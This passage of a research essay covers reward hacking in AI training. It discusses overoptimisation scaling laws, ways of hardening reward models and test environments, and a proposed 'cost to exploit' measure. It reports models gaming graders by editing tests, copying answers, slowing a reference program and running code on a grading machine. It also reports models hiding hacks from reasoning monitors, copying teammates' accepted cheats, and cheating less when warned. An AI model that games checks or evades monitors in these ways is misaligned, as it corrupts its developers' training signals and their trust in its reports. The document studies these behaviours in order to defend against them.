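The number of answers needed to exploit the proxy also depends heavily on what counts as failure. Just past the peak, the chosen answers are still much better than the model's ordinary ones. With β at 0.25, the gold score doesn't fall back to its starting level until d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers, more than 160,000 times as many as it takes to pass the peak. Both figures rely on extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues tested the curve only up to 60,000 answers.

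Larger proxies had a lower β, so they were harder to over-optimise. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't use their curve to work out how much harder a proxy would be to exploit if it were trained on another 10,000 human labels.

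The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's own behaviour step by step to earn more reward. The gold score again rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve, R = d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence to get the same effect, so distances from the two methods are not comparable. Its curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

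The size of the model being trained made little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the peak gold score at almost the same distance. With Firefox, by contrast, a stronger model produced far more exploits from the same flaws. But two model sizes are a small sample, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They expected that the curves might not hold for models that could.

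They also considered a form of repair, in which developers periodically collect new human judgements and train a new reward model. If this happens k times over the course of training, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

which peaks at

d = k × e^(α/β − 1)

Ten reward models thus let training go ten times as far as one. Each new reward model allows the same amount of further training as the last, so successive repairs make the proxy neither harder nor easier to exploit. This result assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. If repairs were making the proxy harder to exploit, α/β would rise from one reward model to the next.

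### Hardening the reward model itself

Developers can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before a trained model finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to generate answers that fool a reward model, then adding these answers to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to hack. Earlier researchers had combined the scores of several reward models, which slowed hacking but did not prevent it.

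*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares language models trained against ordinary reward models with the same language models trained against hardened ones. Those trained against hardened reward models drifted less from their original behaviour, and an AI judge preferred their answers. The AI judge is also a proxy, though, and may share some of the reward model's mistakes.

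*HARVE* (2026) presents 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that uses a known trick. The pairs cover 13 kinds of trick. The method uses a small set of such examples to find the directions in the reward model's internal activity that go with the tricks, then removes them from the model's final scoring step without retraining. This made eight reward models more robust.

A fixed set of pairs shows whether known tricks still work on a reward model, but not how long an exploiter would need to find a new one. Researchers have compared how much computation attack and defence require for text classifiers, which sort text into categories, but a reward model faces an exploiter that learns from the reward model's scores throughout training.

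### Coding tasks before and after a repair

Automated tests are easier to study than reward models, because a researcher can run the code and check whether it works. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 bug-fixing tasks. For 22.4 percent of them, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. With a stronger attacker, the share was 57.8 percent. The tests were no weaker in the second case, so the share of exploitable tasks means little without a description of the attacker.

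A study that counted every passing attempt as an exploit would make the tests look easier to fool than they are, because some attempts pass by solving the task. When Rajan did not show an attacker the correct patch, 31 percent of the attacker's supposed exploits turned out to be that patch.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives one of the clearest before-and-after results. Hardening the tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, at 83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after. Better separation between the model and the grading system did the most, followed by restricting which files the model could reach. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an exploiter would need on average

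1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15 attempts before the repair and 1 ÷ 0.008 = 125 after

or about eight times as many. But the rates are averages over many models and tasks. An average of 0.8 percent could mean that every task gives way once in 125 attempts, or that one task in 125 gives way every time. In the second case, an exploiter who knew which task to choose would need only one attempt.

A more thorough approach is to attack again after each repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one AI agent looks for exploits and another repairs the tests. An audit of 1,968 tasks had found 16 percent exploitable. On KernelBench L1, a set of programming tasks, the repairs stopped every known exploit and every new attack by a stronger model. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the repairs were less effective. The success rate fell from 50 to 39 percent for attacks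 based on documented exploits, and from 39 to 17 percent for attacks without hints.

The repairs removed more than half of the successful attacks by exploiters who had to find exploits without hints, but only about a fifth of those that used documented exploits. A developer who tested only with uninformed exploiters would overestimate how well the repairs protected the tests against someone who had read about earlier exploits.

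*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lets the attacking agent read the grading code but not change it. The process can end early if the agent uses up its attack budget without finding an exploit. By Schechter's reasoning about unclaimed rewards, the budget is then a rough lower limit on the cost to exploit, but only for attackers no better than this one. A single failed search could also be bad luck.

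Developers of large models now use similar methods. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that probes coding tasks for leaked solutions and other weaknesses, and runs again after each repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during one training run, even though the developers had already audited the tasks. In one collection, the model could find the official solution in the project's version history. Some fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits, and the total doesn't show whether later exploits took more effort to find than earlier ones.

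### Willingness to cheat

Software attackers are trying to break in, but a model in training or testing may leave an easy exploit alone. A low rate of cheating can therefore reflect either a proxy that is hard to exploit or a well-behaved model. The safety firm Gray Swan ran leading models through the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Because the scenarios were identical, the difference came from the models.

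Some tests deliberately measure this willingness. ImpossibleBench changes the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses it on models that were given character training, which is meant to instil particular values, and then trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. A proxy that seems safe because today's model behaves well may therefore fail after the model is trained further, even if the proxy stays the same.

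### Repair during training

The most informative study of repair is *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent. Lu, Mao and colleagues trained copies of the same small model (4 billion parameters) on 256 coding tasks. The tasks had eight kinds of weakness, such as tests that the model could edit or answers it could read. Each training run had 160 steps of 256 attempts, or 40,960 attempts. An attempt counted as reward hacking if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden check not used in training.

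In the repaired runs, a detector checked how each passing solution behaved when it ran. If the behavior looked wrong, a larger AI model proposed a repair to the task. The repair took effect only if it left the instructions unchanged, blocked the exploit and still accepted known good solutions. The system then tried the same repair on similar tasks. The model attempting the tasks kept the reward for the attempt that had exposed the weakness, so there was no incentive to hide exploits.

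Reward hacking made up 36.9 percent of all attempts (about 15,100) without repairs and 0.06 percent (about 25) with them. The model also learned more with repairs. Given eight tries at each of 120 new tasks, it solved 46.7 percent, compared with 21.7 percent without repairs. The repairs took 0.49 hours of computing on a graphics processor in total, which is very little for a training run of this kind.

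In the unrepaired run, hacking took off at step 72, after

72 × 256 = 18,432 attempts

A penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour delayed the point at which hacking became common to step 83, or 21,248 attempts, 15 percent more than without the penalty. With repairs, hacking did not become common in 40,960 attempts. These figures are closer than hacking rates to a measure of the effort needed to find an exploit, though the first successful exploit must have come some time before hacking became common.

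Repairs made before training were much less effective. The repair system fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks because the untrained model had not found most of the exploits. In the later training, 37.2 percent of attempts were hacks. Auditing a proxy with a weak exploiter can therefore leave it almost as exploitable as before.

When Lu and colleagues also applied the early repairs to similar tasks, 192 of the 256 tasks were secure before training began. Only 0.05 percent of attempts were hacks, as low a rate as in the fully repaired run, even though the reward proxies for the other 64 tasks were as easy to exploit as before. Lu and colleagues think that securing three quarters of the tasks kept cheating from being rewarded often enough for the model to learn it.

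New exploits also appeared where the old ones were impossible. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues used 32 tasks whose files and tests they had already locked down, so the only remaining weakness was that each task had just two or three test cases. In one task, the correct output was 1 for both public example inputs, 3 and 7. The model learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Such formulas made up 22.3 percent of attempts. The repair system then compared different solutions on new inputs and added tests where they disagreed, which cut the rate to 2.1 percent.

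The experiment shows that locking the test file is only part of the repair, much as patching the entry flaw was only part of the defence against DarkSword. Because these were different tasks, it doesn't show the model moving from one exploit to the next on a single proxy.

| Source | Tasks | Exploit rate before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks for agents with tools | 6.5% | 0.8% |
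| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* | Terminal Bench, documented exploits | 50% | 39% |
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* | Terminal Bench, no hints | 39% | 17% |
| Lu and colleagues | 256 coding tasks, repaired during training | 36.9% | 0.06% |
| Lu and colleagues | 32 locked-down coding tasks | 22.3% | 2.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | Coding tasks, repaired after the model had learned to cheat | 88.3% | 0% |

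The 0 percent in the last row is misleading because the model still exploited weaknesses that had not been repaired. Lu and colleagues took a model that was already cheating on most tasks and began repairing the tasks. Within two steps, it could no longer cheat on them, but on new, unrepaired tasks, 85.7 percent of its attempts were still hacks. A model that had trained with repairs from the start also had a rate at or near zero on the repaired tasks, and it did not cheat on the new ones at all.

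### Cheating that the model no longer mentions

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this often reveals that they are about to cheat. Lu and colleagues penalised the same small model when a monitor found such an admission. Of the model's attempts, 39.6 percent were hacks, slightly more than with no defence. After step 67, the monitor was catching fewer than 1 percent of the hacks. In one case, the model described copying the test answers into its program as "preheating" a cache.

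Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

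These measures can give very different results. Suppose the model produced 1,000 hacks early in training and mentioned 888 of them. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 1,260 at the end, a 26 percent increase, and the model would mention about 801. The number of silent hacks would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. Yet a developer who counted suspicious words would report a 61 percent improvement, and one who counted openly mentioned hacks would report a 10 percent improvement.

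In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. A model can stop mentioning its hacks while still using them, so running the code, as Lu and colleagues did, is a safer way to measure cheating. Undetected hacks make a proxy look harder to exploit than it is, just as undetected zero-days make phones look safer than they are.

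### Exploits that spread between agents

Once one exploiter has found a weakness, others may only need to copy it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem, turning an unproven statement into a trivial one whose proof the grading program accepted. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library where other agents looked for techniques, and the group had soon "solved" every remaining problem.

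Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking spreads between agents in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 percent did. On these figures, a developer who tested these agents one at a time would greatly underestimate how often they would cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

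Part of the effect seems to come from agents inferring that cheating is allowed. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although nothing showed them how. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents in teams that had neither that sentence nor earlier work to look at. Seeing the method also mattered, since most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and about a third of the agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

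The effect varied by model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins.

These results resemble the history of Coruna, whose later users needed far less skill than its developers. They also make a repaired proxy harder to measure. An exploiter that has seen earlier cheats may find a new one quickly because it has a method to adapt or has learned that cheating works. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a different problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. To compare a proxy before and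 after a repair, a developer should therefore start each search with a fresh copy of the exploiter and give it the same information both times.

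## How a cost-to-exploit measure for reward proxies would work

Developers would find an exploit cost more useful than the success rates most experiments report, because they could compare it across repairs and exploiters, and with the size of a planned training run.

The cost to exploit a reward proxy is the expected spending that a stated exploiter needs to find the first new exploit of a given version of the proxy. A judge that played no part in training has to confirm the exploit. If each run costs c on average and has an independent chance p of producing a confirmed exploit, then

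cost to exploit = c ÷ p

A developer would start many runs, each with a fresh copy of the exploiter, then divide the total spending, including failed runs, by the number of successful runs. If each run costs $20 and one in fifty succeeds, the cost to exploit the proxy is $1,000.

No published study appears to have measured this for successive versions of a reward proxy, so the definition and the rules below for grading and counting exploits are new, untested proposals. Parts of them appear in earlier work. The closest precedent is Schechter's cost to break, though it refers to whoever can do the job most cheaply. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that reports on AI-found software flaws include the time to the first useful finding and the cost of failed runs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) counts search steps. Its adversary tried 16 changes per step and took about 15 steps, or 240 tries,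 to find programs that a fixed AI grader permanently overrated.

### What to count as spending

For an exploiter that runs on a commercial AI model, most of the spending is on tokens. Pesoli and colleagues multiply the tokens a model reads and writes by their prices, then add the cost of tools such as test machines. They list Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A run that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost

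2 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $15

If a researcher also spends half an hour on every ten runs, at $150 an hour, each run costs another $7.50. If one run in fifty succeeds, the cost to exploit is $1,125, a third of which is for the researcher's time. The time spent building the exploiter's tools belongs in a separate figure, because the developer can reuse the tools on the next version.

A developer should also record tokens, samples and hours, because dollar prices can change for unrelated reasons. If an AI company halves its prices, the cost to exploit falls by almost half even though the exploiter and the proxy haven't changed.

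The cost of exploiting a reward proxy should not include the cost of judging whether a high score came from cheating, because only the developer needs proof of that. Someone attacking a browser has to find out whether an exploit works, but someone attacking a reward proxy can tell from the high score.

### Confirming, grading and counting exploits

As Rajan found, some supposed exploits are correct solutions. In the audit behind *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, an AI judge classed only 75 percent of 4,848 passing attempts as exploits. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no false positives.

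*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the judge should be kept out of training. It compares the grader used in training with a separate panel of AI judges. When the grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, the two sets of scores stayed close together. A developer who saw only the training scores could not have told these cases apart.

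The judge also needs a rule for doubtful cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show its purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support the decision but isn't required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. OWE-Bench also counts attempts that the environment blocked, but the cost measure should leave those out, since a successful repair produces blocked attempts.

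*Incident-Arena* (2026) separates suspicious behaviour, deliberate exploits, and exploits that also earned the reward. These categories show how clearly an agent cheated and whether the cheating worked, but a developer also needs to know how much of the proxy an exploit defeats. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found 219 flaws in ten popular AI benchmarks, and most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Three levels of severity would capture most of the variation in scope.

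| Severity | What the exploit gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reward on one task | A disk-monitoring script ignores the disks' data and reports faults based on file names |
| High | Reward on every task with the same grader | A nine-line file makes every test in SWE-bench, a set of software bugs, report a pass |
| Critical | Control of the grading system | An agent in an early version of *Incident-Arena* ran its own code on the grading machine |

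The developer would then report one cost for each level. A $50 exploit that works on one task may matter less than a $5,000 exploit that works on all of them.

Counting distinct exploits is difficult. The same 3,632 cheating attempts appear in three papers by overlapping teams, but the papers' counts of exploitable tasks differ. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* counts 323, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* counts 409. The exploitable share of the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0 is 15 percent in the first paper and 53 percent in the third. Some of the benchmarks share tasks, so differences in how researchers remove duplicates probably explain part of the gap.

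A workable rule is to count two exploits as the same if the narrowest repair that stops one also stops the other. In one task, an agent must set up a virtual display that offers three screen resolutions. Agents have cheated by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, and by replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that prints the expected answer. Checking that the command is genuine stops only the last, so they count as three exploits. The rule specifies the narrowest repair because a broad one, such as moving the whole grader to another machine, might stop dozens of unrelated exploits at once.

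Counting runs instead of exploits would also give the wrong total. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, but 80 of those runs contained more than one independent exploit.

### Separating repair from a stronger exploiter

The cost to exploit a proxy can change because the proxy changed or because the exploiter did. To separate these effects, a developer has to test both an older and a newer exploiter against both the original and the repaired proxy. The figures in this example are invented.

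| Exploiter | Original proxy | Repaired proxy | Effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | $1,000 | $8,000 | 8 times the cost |
| Newer | $100 | $600 | 6 times the cost |

The repair clearly worked, since it raised the cost eightfold for the older exploiter and sixfold for the newer one. But the newer exploiter needs only $600 against the repaired proxy, while the older one needed $1,000 before the repair. The newer exploiter cut the cost of attacking the original proxy by a factor of ten, and repair made up only a factor of six:

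$1,000 ÷ 10 × 6 = $600

Repair is therefore losing ground. To break even, it would have had to raise the newer exploiter's cost tenfold.

A developer who tested only the older exploiter would conclude from the eightfold rise that the proxy was much safer. One who tested only the latest exploiter against the latest proxy would see the cost fall from $1,000 to $600 and might conclude that the repair had failed. Getting all four figures requires keeping old exploiters and proxies available, which is easier if the developer holds the models' weights than if it relies on a commercial service that may withdraw the models.

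*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* contains a real version of this table. Three models attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks before and after automatic repair, and a judge confirmed each exploit. Dividing one by the success rate gives the approximate number of attempts per exploit.

| Exploiter | Could read the grading code | Attempts before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
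| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Without the grading code, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest exploiter of the original tasks and Opus 5 was the strongest. Opus 5 needed about twice as many attempts on the repaired tasks as Gemini had needed on the originals, so in this case the repairs more than offset the difference in ability. With the grading code, Opus 5 still needed fewer than two attempts on the repaired tasks. Whether the tasks count as hardened depends on what the exploiter knows, which is why the definition requires specifying the exploiter.

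These figures are in attempts, not dollars, and the price of an attempt may differ greatly between models. The repairs cost an estimated $1.45 per task in AI charges, not counting some of the judging. If the exploiters' charges were also known, a developer could calculate how much each dollar spent on repairs added to the exploiters' costs.

Each measurement needs a new search for attacks rather than a replay of old ones. In the earlier KernelBench test, the researchers generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every repaired version, so the success rate of zero doesn't show what Gemini could have found by searching again. Wang and colleagues repaired their ten benchmarks and then searched again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but the new search found so many others that the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of them.

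### When the search finds nothing

After a good repair, every run may fail. The cost to exploit is then unknown, but the failures still give a lower bound. If each run has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a p of roughly 3/n, so with 95 percent confidence

cost to exploit ≥ nc ÷ 3

A developer who pays for 300 failed runs at $20 each has spent $6,000 and can say that the expected cost of an exploit is at least $2,000. The bound is always about a third of the spending, so a developer can't show that a proxy is expensive to exploit without spending a lot on attempts.

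A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a task is hard to exploit. Both studies that alternate a "hacker" agent with a "fixer" can stop work on a task after three failed attacks in a row. An exploiter that succeeds in 63 percent of its attempts would still fail three in a row about 5 percent of the time. After repair, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on 201 of the 295 tasks it had previously exploited. That is a real improvement across the whole set, but for any one of those 201 tasks it suggests only that an exploit takes more than about one and a half attempts on average.

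The runs also have to be independent. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, later attempts could see earlier failures so that the agent would avoid dead ends. This is a sensible way to look for exploits, but the formula doesn't apply to runs that depend on each other.

Above all, the bound holds only for the exploiter that failed. One KernelBench task rewards agents for making a program faster than a reference version. An agent that could read the grading code slowed the reference down instead, and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents that couldn't read the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. Those failures imply that an agent without the code would need at least 16 attempts on average to find it, but agents with the code used it twice.

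Newer models can overturn a bound in the same way. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, is an attractive reward proxy for training models in mathematics. It relies on a small core program, the kernel, to reject false proofs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel flaw, found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted. Six days later, Lean fixed another flaw, which was revealed by an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Failed searches by earlier models could not have ruled out either flaw.

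### What a market would add

The cost to exploit is a production cost, so it avoids much of the bargaining, scarcity and middlemen's fees that make exploit prices hard to interpret. But it differs from a cost in the software market because a model in training doesn't pay it. The developer pays for the training anyway, and the model comes across exploits while trying to earn reward. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a public wager on whether AI will exploit Lean, notes that some flaws OpenAI reported may have turned up this way rather than through a deliberate search.

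A high cost therefore doesn't deter a model as it might deter a thief. It matters because it suggests how much training the proxy can withstand. If finding an exploit takes m attempts on average and training involves N attempts, the chance of getting through without one is about

e^(−N/m)

The training runs in Lu and colleagues' study had 40,960 attempts each. If finding an exploit takes m attempts on average, an m of 40,960 gives a run of that size only a 37 percent chance of finishing without finding one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require an m of about 800,000. Showing that m is that high through failed searches alone would take three times that many attempts, or 2.4 million, which is nearly 60 times as many as in the training run.

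The calculation is too strict in that a single discovery may not make cheating common, and too lenient in that the model may get better at exploiting the proxy as it trains. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* argues that hacking depends on how training unfolds as well as on how precisely developers specify the reward.

Developers can avoid most of the 2.4 million attempts by testing with an exploiter that has more information than the model they plan to train. In the Terminal Bench study, letting the searching agent read the grading code during repair lowered the success rate of Opus 5's later attacks from 91.2 percent to 63.1 percent, even though Opus 5 had the code too.

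Once a model has found an exploit, other agents can reuse it with almost no effort, as the experiments on the spread of cheating showed. Repairs are also easy to reuse. When agents repaired 100 KernelBench tasks in parallel and shared their work, the final grader for the first task consisted of defences developed on 13 other tasks. A developer should therefore measure how much effort it takes to find an exploit and how widely the exploit works, but should not expect the second user to need as much effort as the first.

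A market would also show how much an exploit is worth to buyers. Flaws in a company's private training rewards have no buyers, because nobody outside the company has much use for them. Public benchmarks are a partial exception, because a high score is good publicity. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

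### Bounties for reward hacks

A developer could create a price by paying outsiders to exploit its reward proxies. No AI company appears to run a standing public bounty for this, although several programmes are similar.

| Programme | Payment | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's challenge for gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | $500,000 prize pool | New flaws in a released model, including reward hacking |
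| OpenAI's safety bounty | Varies | Harm to users and abuse of its products |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, 2026 | $50,000 | One method that defeats all the tested biology safeguards |
| Vercel's sandbox challenge, August 2026 | Up to $50,000 per flaw, $1 million in total | Breaking out of the isolated system where AI agents run code |
| Prime Intellect's environment programme | Varies | Building training tasks |

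OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming challenge is the nearest match. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its topics included reward-hacking exploits and that each entrant could submit up to five distinct issues. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) gives the size of the prize pool. But the contest asked people to find bad behaviour in a finished model, not flaws in the reward that trained it. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, and SecurityWeek lists attacks on AI agents among the bounty's main subjects.

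OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* has the clearest posted price. The company raised it from $25,000 to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, so a more secure model can't be the only reason for the increase. Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox* describes a target closer to a training system, since training tasks also rely on sandboxes. In its *prime environments PR guidelines*, Prime Intellect offers money for building tasks rather than breaking them.

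Some communities reward this work without cash. On the programming site Codeforces, members can submit inputs that expose wrong solutions, and the site adds each successful input to its tests. *every benchmark is broken* recommends social and financial incentives for maintaining AI benchmarks. In a Lean community (2024) discussion of a scheme that paid for proofs, Kim Morrison asked the scheme's creator to post a bounty for a proof of "False". Someone could win that bounty only by exploiting a flaw in the checking, so it would have been an almost perfect bounty for a reward hack.

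Bounties would be most useful for exploits that a developer's own models miss. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* found that people had devised exploits requiring creative leaps that its agents didn't make. An unclaimed bounty on a reward proxy would also be easier to interpret than an unclaimed bounty from Apple or Google, because researchers could not sell the exploit to a broker for more.

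Secrecy is the main difficulty. Outsiders can't attack a proxy they can't see, and a published exploit may end up in the training data of later models. Shared public tasks avoid part of this problem, and they clearly need testing. *Avalon-M1* reports that one public collection returned the names of hidden tests to the model and another left reference solutions in a part of the project the model could read. A company that buys tasks from contractors would also have to make sure that nobody planted a flaw to collect the bounty.

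### Ways the measure could mislead

The confirming judge may make the same mistakes as the proxy. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fool the AI judge scoring it into accepting its answers by adding increasingly complex code to them. If the confirming judge had been a similar model, it might have accepted them too, making the measured cost far too high. A different kind of judge helps but is not a complete defence. The independent Lean checker nanoda did not have the second kernel flaw from July, but Lean reports that the flaw's discoverer, Ramana Kumar, wrote a proof that exploited both that flaw and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

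That proof needed two flaws instead of one, so a second judge should at least raise the cost of an exploit. According to Lean's own presentation, disagreement between independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Some artificial tasks allow an exact judge, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests the judge more aggressively by training a "hacker" model to get high scores while avoiding detection by an auditor.

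Developers can also estimate how much a judge misses by planting exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) in command-line tasks, so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one. If a judge recognises 80 percent of the planted exploits, a measured cost of $1,000 should come down to about

$1,000 × 0.8 = $800

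The correction would be too small if real exploits are harder to recognise than planted ones.

Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In a small experiment from BlueDot Impact, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in all ten runs of one task. After the researcher added a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, the model cheated in three of ten. The task was equally easy to exploit both times, but a measure based on how often the model cheated would have put the cost to exploit more than three times higher with the warning.

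The exploiter should therefore have clear instructions to look for exploits, so that the test measures ability and not willingness. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples each found about 35 percent of new kinds of exploit when asked to look. When not asked, one still exploited about 25 percent of cases and the other fewer than 5 percent. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a prompt telling a model that hacking is helpful because it reveals weaknesses in the training tasks. Instructions can't stop a model from deliberately holding back, but training logs can help reveal it. If a model finds exploits in training that it missed in a requested search of similar cost, the earlier estimate of the cost to exploit was too high.

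Developers may tune a proxy to raise its measured cost to exploit, and the easiest way to do that is to make the proxy reject almost everything. This happened by accident on KernelBench, where the final repaired grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had blocked a standard programming function that most honest solutions needed, and the one reference solution used to check the repairs didn't call that function. After the researchers relaxed two of the repairs, at least 92 percent of honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed. Developers should therefore always report the share of honest solutions that a proxy accepts alongside its cost to exploit.

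Developers might also keep repairing a proxy until one familiar exploiter fails, while others can still exploit it as easily as before. The Terminal Bench study guarded against this by using a weak model for the repairs and three stronger ones for the final test. A company could go further and let an outside group choose the exploiters for the final test.

An average can hide one disastrous exploit. After the Terminal Bench repairs, 12.1 percent of Opus 5's attacks without the grading code succeeded. If every task had been equally hard to exploit, about 32 percent of them would have been exploited at least once in three attempts. Only 17.6 percent were, so the successes were concentrated in about 18 tasks, where roughly two attempts in three worked. The average of 8.3 attempts per exploit is therefore too high for those tasks and too low for the other 84. Reporting the easiest exploit at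 each level of severity would reveal the weak spots.

The cost of finding the cheapest exploit doesn't measure how much damage exploits can do. A critical exploit that costs $50,000 to find may be worse than a hundred cheap ones, particularly if it reaches systems outside the task. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, discusses reward hacking as one of the alignment lessons. A developer should probably repair every exploit this serious that it finds, whatever the measured cost.

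*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that developers cannot realistically patch every hack, because models have so many possible actions, especially in long tasks. The cost to exploit could test this claim, because if the supply of easy exploits were endless, the cost would stay flat however many a developer fixed. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 without access to the grading code needed an average of 3.3 attempts per exploit before any repairs, 7.6 after five rounds of repair, and only 8.3 after ten more.

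The slowdown could mean that the weak model doing the repairs could no longer find exploits, and that a stronger one might make further progress. But changing the grader can't repair some tasks. One task requires an agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test system, the grader can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so the exploit will stay easy until someone redesigns the system.
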